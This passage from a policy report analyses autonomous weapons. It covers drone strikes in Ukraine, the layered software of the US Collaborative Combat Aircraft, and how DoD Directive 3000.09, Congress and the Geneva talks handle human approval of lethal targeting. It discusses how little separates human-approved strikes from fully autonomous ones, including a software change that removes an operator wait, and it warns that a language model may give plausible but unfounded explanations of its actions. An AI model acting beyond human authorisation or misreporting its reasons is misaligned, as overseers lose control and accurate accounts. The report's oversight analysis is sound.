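Read charitably, the brief uses two standards of autonomy. Just before the first statement, it describes a genuinely autonomous system as one that receives a goal and works out how to achieve it, including planning its own route, finding the target and deciding how to strike. A V2U that follows a route and uses images loaded by its crew would not meet this standard, but it could still be fully autonomous in the looser sense that nobody controls it after launch. The brief never draws this distinction, so a reader could quote it in support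 of either position.

The brief also drops the word "likely" without giving new evidence about the V2U, although the modem from February 2026 was a reason for more caution. The claim that Russia learns from every engagement is doubtful for drones with no link, because a drone that destroys itself without transmitting anything gives Russian developers no data on what it recognised or attacked. They would have to learn from other drones watching the strike, from Ukrainian footage, or from the reconnaissance version of the V2U, which lands by parachute.

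The Molfar study is more careful. It states as fact that Russia has weapons that navigate without satellites or keep homing after losing contact with the operator, but it cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that Russia also has drones and missiles that search for and choose their own targets.

### The earlier dispute over the Kargu-2

The argument over the Kargu-2 in Libya was similar and concerned the United Nations panel's wording. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft, or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating forces and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Many news reports took this to mean that a machine had killed people on its own for the first time.

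The panel's wording does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked the retreating troops autonomously. The "or" leaves open which kind of weapon attacked them, and "programmed to attack" describes an ability rather than an event. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 operating autonomously. STM, the manufacturer, replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. Neither the panel nor STM published a flight log, the software from a recovered drone or a record of a particular attack, any of which might have resolved the question.

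The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is considerably better than the evidence about the Kargu-2. The date, the place and the names of the dead are known, reporters saw similar drones with the computers still inside, and experts say they have read the software. STM could also point to operator controls in the Kargu-2's design, whereas a Molniya without an antenna can't receive an operator's commands. But in both cases, nobody has produced a record of what the software did in the last seconds of the flight.

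### Working out what failed, and who is answerable

The Molniya hit a building instead of a tank. At least four causes could explain this, and each would leave different traces and lead to different people.

| Possible failure | Record that would reveal it | People whose work it would call into question |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation: the drone misjudged its own position | Logged position estimates, compared with the stored terrain images | Developers of the navigation software, or whoever loaded the images |
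| Recognition: the software mistook part of the building for a tank | Saved camera frames with the software's labels | Those who chose the training images and tested the software |
| Terminal guidance: the software found a tank but steered into the building in front of it | Camera frames together with the steering commands | Developers of the guidance, and whoever approved its use among buildings |
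| Mission planning: the crew entered the wrong point, or a direction of approach that the building blocked | The mission file and the written order | The crew and its commander |

Ukraine might be able to investigate the first three if the computer kept a log and its memory survived the explosion. Without a log, investigators could load the software from an unexploded Molniya onto a similar computer and show it images of the approach to the petrol station. If it repeatedly marked the building as a tank, a recognition error would become a much more likely explanation. The test would need the same version of the software and similar camera images, because even a small mismatch can change the result, as it did with Remote Agent's asteroid file.

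The drone's computer may also hold the mission file, which would show where the crew sent the drone. The order, which is in Russia, would show who chose the petrol station, what they knew about the people there and whether anyone had approved an experimental weapon for use in a city. The Russian unit cannot fully explain the flight either, because the drone had no link and sent it no video. Each side therefore holds part of the record, and the two are at war. The British inquiry into the Tornado, by contrast, could draw on evidence from both countries involved.

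Evidence from a party to a war also needs outside checking. The lack of encryption made the experts' work easier, but it also made the files easier to alter. If an independent laboratory copied the memory and documented who had handled the computer since the crash, other specialists could check the Ukrainian interpretation of the code. That would also settle whether the computer came from the fatal drone.

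Finding the faulty function would not be enough to assign responsibility for the deaths. If every function had worked, the drone would have hit a propane tank at a petrol station in a city on a weekday morning, and it might have killed more people. The failure affected where the drone exploded, but the people who sent it there had already accepted the danger to anyone nearby. Whether they were legally entitled to do so depends mainly on their orders and what they knew.

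The attack on the market at Velykyi Burluk would be harder to trace to anyone. If an operator saw the crowd over the modem link and ordered the dive, that operator is responsible. If the V2Us selected the crowd themselves, nobody chose that market, and investigators would have to look at the people who decided what kinds of object the drones could attack and sent them on a route near a village. The drones' software might show which kinds of object were allowed, but investigators would need Russian records or witnesses to identify who chose them.

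## Uncrewed combat aircraft: separate software for flying, for the mission and for the group

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters on strike, reconnaissance and jamming missions. The Air Force is separating the jets' software functions before the aircraft enter service, and buying those functions from different companies. The lowest layer of software flies the aircraft, the one above it carries out the mission, and the top layer divides tasks among several aircraft.

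### Three layers

The Air Force calls the lowest layer flight autonomy. It keeps the aircraft stable, steers it and stops it from exceeding its physical limits. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies this layer because it depends closely on the airframe.

Mission autonomy runs above the flight software and turns a task into manoeuvres and sensor use. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use the CCAs, said on an officers' panel that mission autonomy is "essentially the pilot in the seat" (Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, transcript, 2026).

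The top layer decides which aircraft does what. Shield AI, which sells mission software, calls this layer "autonomy management" and places it in a command centre. The other two layers run on board the aircraft. In the Air Force's plans, a person does much of the top layer's work. This is usually the pilot of a nearby crewed fighter, whom officers call the "quarterback".

The layers are not always clearly separated. Shield AI assigns avoiding terrain and obstacles to the lowest layer, but Jensen lists avoiding other aircraft among the first skills that the mission software has to demonstrate.

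### One order, down the layers and back up

Suppose a fighter pilot wants two CCAs to patrol an area and report any aircraft they find. In simplified form, the order would travel like this:

1. The pilot enters the task on a tablet, which sends it over a data link. The order gives the aim and leaves out headings and speeds. The Aerospace America article *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* calls such orders "intent-based" and explains that they let one person manage several aircraft.
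2. The pilot, or coordinating software, gives each aircraft half of the area.
3. The mission software on each aircraft plans a route through its half, points the sensors and requests a series of headings, heights and speeds.
4. The flight software checks these requests against the aircraft's limits, then moves the control surfaces and adjusts the engine.

The flight software then reports back to the mission software on the aircraft's position, its condition and whether it has carried out each request. The mission software compares these reports with its plan, corrects the route and adds what the sensors have detected. If one aircraft finds something, the pilot or the coordinating software can send the other for a second look. Jensen says the messages returning to the tablet should also show whether the aircraft is following the pilot's commands.

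Northrop Grumman has performed a similar task with its Talon IQ test aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page reports that Shield AI's software flew a combat air patrol and target engagement manoeuvres before the aircraft switched to Northrop's own software.

### When a task breaks a safety limit

The shortest route to the patrol area may cross airspace reserved for others. A CCA has to stay in its "block", the airspace assigned to it, because a strike may involve 150 aircraft whose crews rely on it to stay there. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), an Air Force engineering briefing, lists managing such zones, changing plans rapidly and handling errors as capabilities to test in flight. It does not describe how the layers would resolve a conflict.

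A patent for another autonomy system, *Adaptive Autonomy System Architecture*, describes one possible method. The software checks the planned tasks against preset constraints and instructs the flight controller to carry them out only if none breaks a constraint. It monitors the aircraft for errors during the flight.

When a route fails such a check, the mission software needs to receive the reason. Otherwise, it might keep requesting the same route while the aircraft circles and burns fuel. With the reason, it can plan a longer route. If no route is permitted, it should return the task to the pilot or the coordinating software, which can give it to another aircraft. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, consider robust onboard decision-making of this kind a key challenge in making uncrewed aircraft more autonomous.

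A partial refusal can be harder to notice. The flight software might accept a command for a sharp turn but make the turn gentler to protect the airframe. The aircraft then flies a wider curve than the mission software planned and arrives late or in the wrong place. Both programs have worked correctly, but the plan is out of date until the mission software detects the difference.

The two layers might also react differently to the same hazard. For example, both might detect an approaching aircraft, but one turns left while the other turns right. The usual remedy is to let the lower layer override the other. This makes the aircraft more predictable, but also prevents it from breaking a limit in the rare case when that would be sensible, for example by overstressing its wings to dodge a missile. Engineers and commanders therefore have to decide before the flight which limits are absolute.

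A safety layer of this kind does nothing to stop the mission software from choosing the wrong target. If the software mistook an airliner for a bomber, the aircraft could intercept it while staying within every limit on speed, height and airspace.

### One interface for every supplier

The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the government-owned standard that connects the layers. Liu and Noble describe it as a messaging standard that works on any aircraft. It defines the messages that mission software exchanges with the flight software below and with the people or command systems above. A company can therefore write mission software once and move it between compliant aircraft with limited changes. The Air Force has also developed a test harness, a program suppliers can use to check that their software follows the standard. It published the A-GRA on 28 July 2026, according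 to its announcement *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

Anduril's prototype YFQ-44A switched between two companies' mission software during a flight on 24 February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The aircraft took off and flew itself to a set point, where Shield AI's software, Hivemind, took over and completed a series of test tasks. The aircraft then switched to Anduril's software, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the aircraft landed.

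Estimates differ on how long a transfer takes. The Air Force promises "hours rather than months" on its A-GRA page, but in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Ben Bradley of Shield AI said a transfer to a new aircraft takes weeks. Both may be right if the weeks cover the first integration and the hours cover later swaps.

Liu and Noble write that UCI, a related command standard used by both the CCA and the F-22 fighter, lacks a common implementation. Individual programmes have added their own extensions, so messages between them need translation. A new version is meant to give everyone the same core set of messages. In June 2026 the Air Force was still making the A-GRA's definitions more precise, to reduce the risk of mismatches between the mission software and the aircraft or command system directing it.

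### Tests and purchases through late 2026

In early February 2026, General Atomics' YFQ-42A prototype flew with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. A person on the ground sent it commands for more than four hours. On 12 February, the U.S. Air Force announced in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that it was testing Sidekick on this aircraft and Hivemind on Anduril's. By the end of the month, an F-22 had also directed a drone standing in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, using the equipment the Air Force intends to field.

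On 17 June the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production as the FQ-42 and FQ-44. It planned to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). The price is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, told reporters that it met the goal of about a third of an F-35's cost, or less than roughly $30 million each. In September the plan grew to at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

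The Air Force bought the mission software separately from the aircraft. It can order licences from a pool of six companies for six years, and three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) won contracts for a six-month contest. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that one or two of the three will continue for another six months. The Air Force expects to choose a main software supplier by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the aircraft.

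In September, Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* reported that the aircraft would take part in the Emerald Flag exercise. By December, four CCAs were undergoing their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

### What still needs a person's consent

Air Force announcements call the CCA "semi-autonomous" but do not list which actions a person must approve. If the Air Force is using the definition in the Pentagon's weapons directive, a person would have to select what a CCA attacks, but the aircraft could fly, search and track without approval. However, the Air Force also applies the word to flight testing, where it may mean only that someone on the ground gives the aircraft its tasks.

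The officers on the February panel did not settle this either. They described people assigning tasks and checking that the aircraft were carrying them out, and Helfrich said the programme was taking its first steps towards releasing weapons. Liu and Noble mention "auths" among the messages that pass between a CCA and the aircraft directing it. This probably means authorisations, so the interface may include messages that give consent, but the briefing does not specify which actions require it.

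Pilots have already handed over many smaller decisions. Helfrich recalled that pilots testing the tablet initially wanted all the information and control over everything the CCA did. After watching it perform a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and preferred to order whole "plays", as in American football. This takes less of their attention, which matters because managing other aircraft while flying one's own is still mentally demanding, according to Jensen. (Researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the operator's fan-out.) But a pilot's consent to one play covers many choices that the pilot used to make separately.

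A lost link makes consent even harder. Collins Aerospace advertises in *Collins Collaborative Mission Autonomy is ready today* that its software pursues objectives within "operator-directed" rules of engagement even when the team is fragmented. Shield AI promises mission software that can finish a task without communications or human input. These are sales claims about the software in general, and neither company specifies whether the CCA version could fire while the link is down. If it could, the pilot would be consenting through rules set earlier, much as a Harpy crew does.

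According to *Just Security*, Anduril's Altius drones can run the whole cycle from search to attack, but they stop at one step to ask an operator and wait for the answer. As with the Ukrainian modules, removing that wait would probably take only a software change.

The operator's remaining decision can also be narrow. If several Altius drones have already found targets and divided them among themselves, the operator can still reject an attack, but the software has determined which targets the operator considers and which drone would strike each one.

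### Decisions made in the network

Software can coordinate far more than a pair of jets. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, connects the around 400 types of drone the country uses. CSIS traces Delta to 2016, when volunteers drew a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. Developers gradually added identification of friendly units, live video with AI analysis, secure messaging, and tools that keep drones out of each other's way. Delta now combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones, electronic sensors and civilians who write to a chatbot.

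A system like this can separate the choice of target from the weapon. Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a missile launcher, software on a server recognises it and ranks it as the most urgent target, and the network sends the nearest armed drone to attack it. The armed drone only has to navigate and attack, so an engineer inspecting it would find nothing that selects targets. If no person approved the server's selection, the mission would have run without human intervention, even though no single machine could have completed it alone.

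CSIS concludes that the lethal decision lies in the software that commands the drones, and it proposes that the Pentagon define such software as a weapon. But it also reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides to engage. CSIS expects the command software to make decisions across the whole attack "eventually", so Delta is better evidence that the connections exist than that software already decides when to engage.

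Swarmer, a company that supplies Ukrainian forces, sells software that lets drones work as a group without a lead drone. Each drone makes its own decisions from the information it has, and the drones exchange messages over encrypted radio. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, describes several levels of autonomy in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*. At the lowest, one pilot sends many drones to a target area. At the next, the drones choose among targets that the user has already approved and attack on their own. At the highest, which Swarmer had not yet deployed, the user would mark an area and approve a type of target, such as any truck that appears there in the next 15 minutes.

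Fink says that people still make the life-and-death decisions. That is a fair description if they approve particular targets in advance, but it is a stretch if their approval covers any truck in a marked area. Under the Pentagon's directive, American forces using that highest level would probably be using an autonomous weapon, as they would with a Harpy, regardless of what each drone could do on its own.

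The United States has no system like Delta that connects everything. According to CSIS, each American drone maker supplies coordinating software that works only with its own drones. The A-GRA lets companies replace the software inside an aircraft, but connecting drones from several makers also requires agreement on who assigns the tasks.

### The case for keeping the layers apart

Flight software needs slow, thorough testing because one error can destroy the aircraft, while tactics have to change as soon as an enemy adapts. Keeping flight and mission software strictly separate lets a programmer correct a tactic without touching the code that keeps the aircraft in the air. It also lets the Air Force replace a disappointing supplier without replacing the aircraft. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for software that satisfies its users.

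A protected lower layer also lets test pilots try immature software. The Air Force does this with the X-62, a modified F-16 with a crew to monitor safety. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of its test pilot school, says in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force* that the aircraft's built-in boundaries mean neither it nor the crew is "ever really at risk", even when the software performs poorly.

Separating flight software from mission software is useful but does not fully protect airworthiness. In its July announcement, the U.S. Air Force promised mission updates "without impacting airworthiness", but in an earlier engineering briefing, *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), it claimed only to minimise the impact. The briefing's wording is more accurate because a new tactic might call for untested hard turns at low speed, even if the flight software stays the same.

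The lower layer can also fail. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The review found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). David Alexander, president of the company's aircraft division, told Trimble in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. He said the CCA needed a new autopilot for sharp turns, which had made only about 43 flights.

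The new autopilot also applies the limits that protect the aircraft from excessive commands. A new type of aircraft needs new flight software, so early in a programme the flight software that the other layers rely on may have had little testing. Helfrich told Breaking Defense that the response to the crash supported the decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. Accepting risk in testing is reasonable for an uncrewed prototype over a desert, provided the tests continue long enough to find the remaining faults.

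Some companies reject this separation. Skydio, an American drone maker, told Inside Unmanned Systems that it designs perception, planning and control together to optimise them as one system. The customer then has one company to hold responsible, but loses the freedom to change the software.

### Many suppliers and untested combinations

Using separate suppliers for software and aircraft increases the number of combinations to test. By the end of February 2026, companies and officials had announced flights of three pairings: Sidekick on General Atomics' aircraft, and Hivemind and Lattice on Anduril's. With two aircraft, there are six possible pairings for the three companies in the current software contest and 12 for the full pool of six software suppliers. Each update adds another version to test, and aircraft with different software may fly in the same group.

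Suppliers partly make up for limited flight testing with simulation. Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Shield AI must be able to fly both aircraft in simulation, but that the Air Force paired the company with only one for flight tests because time was short. Helfrich said that both Sidekick and Hivemind behaved in the air as they had in simulation, although the team was still learning how to account for winds.

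The pace of updates may be a bigger problem than the number of pairings. Jensen hopes a pilot will one day report a fault after a flight and find corrected software on the aircraft the next morning. Automated tests could check a great deal overnight, but only in situations someone had thought to include. NASA's managers faced a similar choice with Remote Agent in 1999 and refused to load an overnight patch.

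Responsibility for the software is also divided. Under the Air Force's 2025 plan, the aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight software and integrates another company's mission software, while the government owns the interface between them. Anduril may therefore have to integrate software from Shield AI and Collins, its rivals in the current contest. If an aircraft with a rival's software performs badly, each company has a commercial reason to blame the other's software or the interface.

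Jensen expects that "potentially dozens of different people" will deal with a single CCA during a mission, as one pilot hands it over to another. If the aircraft attacked the wrong target, investigators would have to establish whose order it was following, what that person had approved and whether a later controller knew about the order. They would also need to determine whether the mission software made the wrong request or the flight software mishandled a correct one.

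General Atomics was able to trace the April crash to its own autopilot. A fault that arises only when two companies' programs interact would be harder to assign, because each company could show that its own part passed its tests. A time-stamped record of the messages sent between layers through the shared interface may help, because it would show which program sent what. Helfrich's team is working out which commands and what logic it can extract for debriefings, and Jensen would like to ask a language model why the aircraft acted as it did. The model's answer would be useful to an investigator only if it drew on the message record, since a language model can also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the flight.

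## What the rules for autonomous weapons examine

A rule about autonomous weapons can apply to a function such as selecting targets, to the weapon that performs it, or to the whole mission, including the people and other machines involved. The choice matters because several connected machines can complete a mission without human intervention even if none could do so alone. Most existing rules define the weapons they cover by one or two functions, and their requirements mostly concern the weapon itself. The few requirements that concern the mission are often the vaguest.

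### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributes the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and adds that the core of the policy stayed the same. The current text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (Department of Defense, 2023), applies to armed systems and excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and mines. The directive therefore does not cover a surveillance drone that finds targets for other machines, unless the Pentagon treats the drone as part of a larger weapon system.

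The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

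The phrase does not mean that a person must approve each attack. The directive sets conditions for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input, but does not ban them. It was therefore misleading for a defence official to tell the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but that is also true of landmines.

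Commanders can also exercise judgment before activation, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The requirement therefore covers mission planning, but the directive does not limit how much time may pass between a judgment and the strike.

The rules also require a weapon to complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commanders intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shooting is right, the Patriot director who ordered launchers to be made ready needed this information.

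The 2023 revision removed one useful safeguard from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The original required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they could not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The general duty to stop or ask partly covers this case, but it is less explicit about a lost link, which is when it would be most tempting to rely on an uncrewed combat aircraft's software alone.

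### Testing how functions combine

The directive requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and which may appear only when parts of a system interact. The deadlock in Remote Agent was a fault of this kind.

The most precise provision concerns software changes. The Department of Defense describes a system by its operating states and a "state transition matrix", which shows how it can move from one state to another. A drone might have states for searching, tracking, waiting for approval and attacking. If it can enter the attacking state only from the waiting state, a person has to act before every attack. A software update that let it go straight from tracking to attacking would change only one entry in the matrix, but the drone could then complete a mission without human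 approval. The directive says that changes to the matrix may require new tests of the whole system, so a tester who follows it has a good chance of catching such an update.

The standard for passing is less precise. Developers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Under the directive, this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify, while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive also does not expressly require anyone to test a mission that combines several separately approved systems, although a demanding test director could insist on it.

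### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check the test results, the training and whether engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages.

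Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to operate as autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, with the same restriction on targets
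- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

A new system like Patriot, built to protect a base from missiles, would probably qualify for the second exemption. Exempting it is reasonable because the crew may have only seconds to respond and the intended targets have nobody on board. But an exemption based on intended targets assumes that the system classifies targets correctly, and this one relies on operators to catch mistakes. In 2003, a system of this type classified crewed aircraft as missiles, its supervisors made the same mistake, and three aircrew died.

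A Harpy in American service would need the full review, because it selects its own targets and is not defensive in the sense the exemptions require. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft would be exempt as long as it had no mode intended for autonomous attack. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

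The Pentagon's directive does not rule out any type of autonomous weapon in advance, which is one reason campaigners dislike it. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can tell whether anything has changed. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, which may contain some of the new policy.

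The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update. AI systems must respect the chain of command, and the policy must fit the administration's aims, which include removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment and making sure that AI is reliable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The memorandum does not specify whether correction must be possible during each mission or only over the weapon's lifetime. A drone with no radio link could meet only the second requirement, provided engineers could study the results after a flight and correct the software before the next mission.

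Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the Pentagon might move too fast, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He thought the existing text could accommodate new technology and that the military would want reliable weapons in any case.

The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising around these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want a new four-star command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by 1 October 2027. Unless the rules are updated before then, the command will start out under those from 2023.

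### The scattered tanks

In Just Security's example, a tank formation scatters before a brigade's drone swarm arrives. The approval may no longer cover what the drones find, even though the drones have not changed since launch, so examining the weapon alone is not enough.

At launch, the classification is fairly easy, because a particular formation of tanks counts as a "specific target group". By the time the drones arrive, the tanks may be hidden among trees and farm buildings. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour could travel 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes after reconnaissance spotted the formation, so a swarm that had lost the formation might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. It could find tanks from another unit, or a crew trying to surrender.

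Whether the original approval still applies depends largely on whether the drones can identify the tanks the commander selected. If a reconnaissance aircraft followed each tank continuously and passed on its position, the swarm could attack those tanks even though they were no longer in formation. If the aircraft lost them, the drones' recognition software could probably identify a vehicle only as a tank, or a certain model of tank, which is not enough to show that it belongs to a specific target group. Drones that attacked any matching tank would therefore be selecting targets themselves, and the brigade would be using an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon might have approved only as a semi-autonomous one.

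The duty to stop or ask is a partial answer, since it seems to require the swarm to abandon the attack or consult an operator. But the drones would first have to detect that the formation had broken up, which is a separate function that somebody has to design and test. They would also need a working link to consult an operator. If jamming had cut the link, they would be allowed only to abort, and a commander sending a swarm against advancing tanks might be very reluctant to program that in.

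Shortening the interval between approval and attack would also help. The directive counts some homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on after launch, if crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. Crews can reasonably be expected to meet this condition for a short flight to a known position, but it is much harder to meet when the targets have had 20 minutes to move.

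According to Just Security, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be legally responsible, or on what basis, if the swarm attacked unlawfully after the tanks scattered. The commander's judgment may have been sound when approving the target.

### Two proposals for changing the definitions

Just Security proposes keeping the Pentagon's existing categories and explaining more clearly how they apply. It recommends that the Pentagon specify how tightly a target group must be defined and issue guidance on what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks and propose courses of action to commanders. The existing categories give little indication of where such agents belong.

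CSIS wants to broaden the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any agent that can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that commands munitions and directs the force. CSIS argues that this follows from the directive's logic, because the existing definition depends on the human's role in targeting rather than on what the system is made of.

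The proposals can be compared by applying them to a networked mission of the kind Delta might one day run. In such a mission, a reconnaissance drone finds a target, a server selects it and an armed drone attacks it without anyone's approval.

The current directive handles this mission badly if each machine is examined separately. It excludes the reconnaissance drone because that drone is unarmed. The armed drone is not autonomous by itself, because it cannot select targets. It is not semi-autonomous either, because that category requires an operator to select the target, and in this mission a program does. The Pentagon could avoid the problem by treating all three machines as one weapon system. Its military dictionary defines the term broadly, as weapons together with the related equipment, personnel and other things they need to function. Taken together, the machines clearly select and engage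 targets without an operator. But if different offices had bought them, it might be unclear who should submit the combination for review, and each office could truthfully report that its own purchase was exempt.

CSIS's definition would improve the rules by explicitly covering the server's software. But CSIS also says the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. Read literally, this would include software that only suggests a target to an analyst, and perhaps software that schedules ammunition deliveries, which is more than the three senior officials could review. The definition could also miss a system in which one program selects the target and another authorises the launch, because neither program does both. Closing that gap would require wording that covers programs that together select and engage a target.

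Clearer categories would help most with the scattered tanks. They would help less with the split mission, unless the Pentagon also stated that connected machines count as one system and that selection by software never counts as selection by an operator. Those statements would move the Pentagon partway towards CSIS's position. *Just Security* itself accepts that a network of connected platforms could challenge definitions that focus on the individual weapon.

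The two proposals are compatible, and the Pentagon would probably need both. The CSIS proposal mainly addresses which machines the rules cover, and the *Just Security* proposal mainly addresses how far a person's approval extends. Under either, a reviewer could begin by following one target from detection to strike and trying to identify the person who selected it. If no person did, the mission used an autonomous weapon, regardless of which machine made the choice.

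### Congress

Congress spent much of 2026 considering whether to put parts of the directive into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI in nuclear targeting, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately.

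The draft also contains a longer list of technical requirements than the directive. Systems would have to:

- allow human supervision, and include a way to intervene or stop them
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

The first three requirements are hard to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. Taken literally, they could rule out an American weapon like the Harpy, depending largely on whether supervision had to last for the whole mission. The committee probably did not intend this, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

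The record-keeping requirement may be the most useful, because a record of a drone's selection would show what it recognised, if the memory survived. Investigators of the Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia had to infer from code what the drone might have recognised. The committee also wants a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could reveal faults that arise between systems, which reviews of individual weapons would miss. However, the Pentagon office that would oversee testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

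Senator Mark Kelly contributed a provision to keep human authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The draft uses "ultimate human responsibility" alongside the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS notes that the text does not detail what that judgment would look like, while the Arms Control Association sees the technical list as an attempt to elaborate on it. Both are right in a sense, because the list describes what the machine must permit but does not specify what the person must know or decide.

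In the autumn, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was pressing lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the bill (Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Congress had not enacted it by early December.

### The talks in Geneva

International negotiations have moved more slowly. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. They later set up a group of government experts. Ten years after the first mandate, the United Nations called for a binding treaty by 2026, but governments have missed that goal. Just Security attributes this partly to disagreement over definitions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* confirms that international forums have not agreed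 on a definition.

The experts have a working definition, which they kept revising after their chair circulated a draft in November 2024. That draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. The word "combination" makes this definition better suited than the American one to a mission whose functions are in different machines. A reconnaissance drone, a server and an armed drone could plausibly form one integrated combination. The draft leaves unclear how closely the components must be connected. An armed drone that receives one set of coordinates from a server is less obviously "integrated" with it than a drone that receives continuous guidance.

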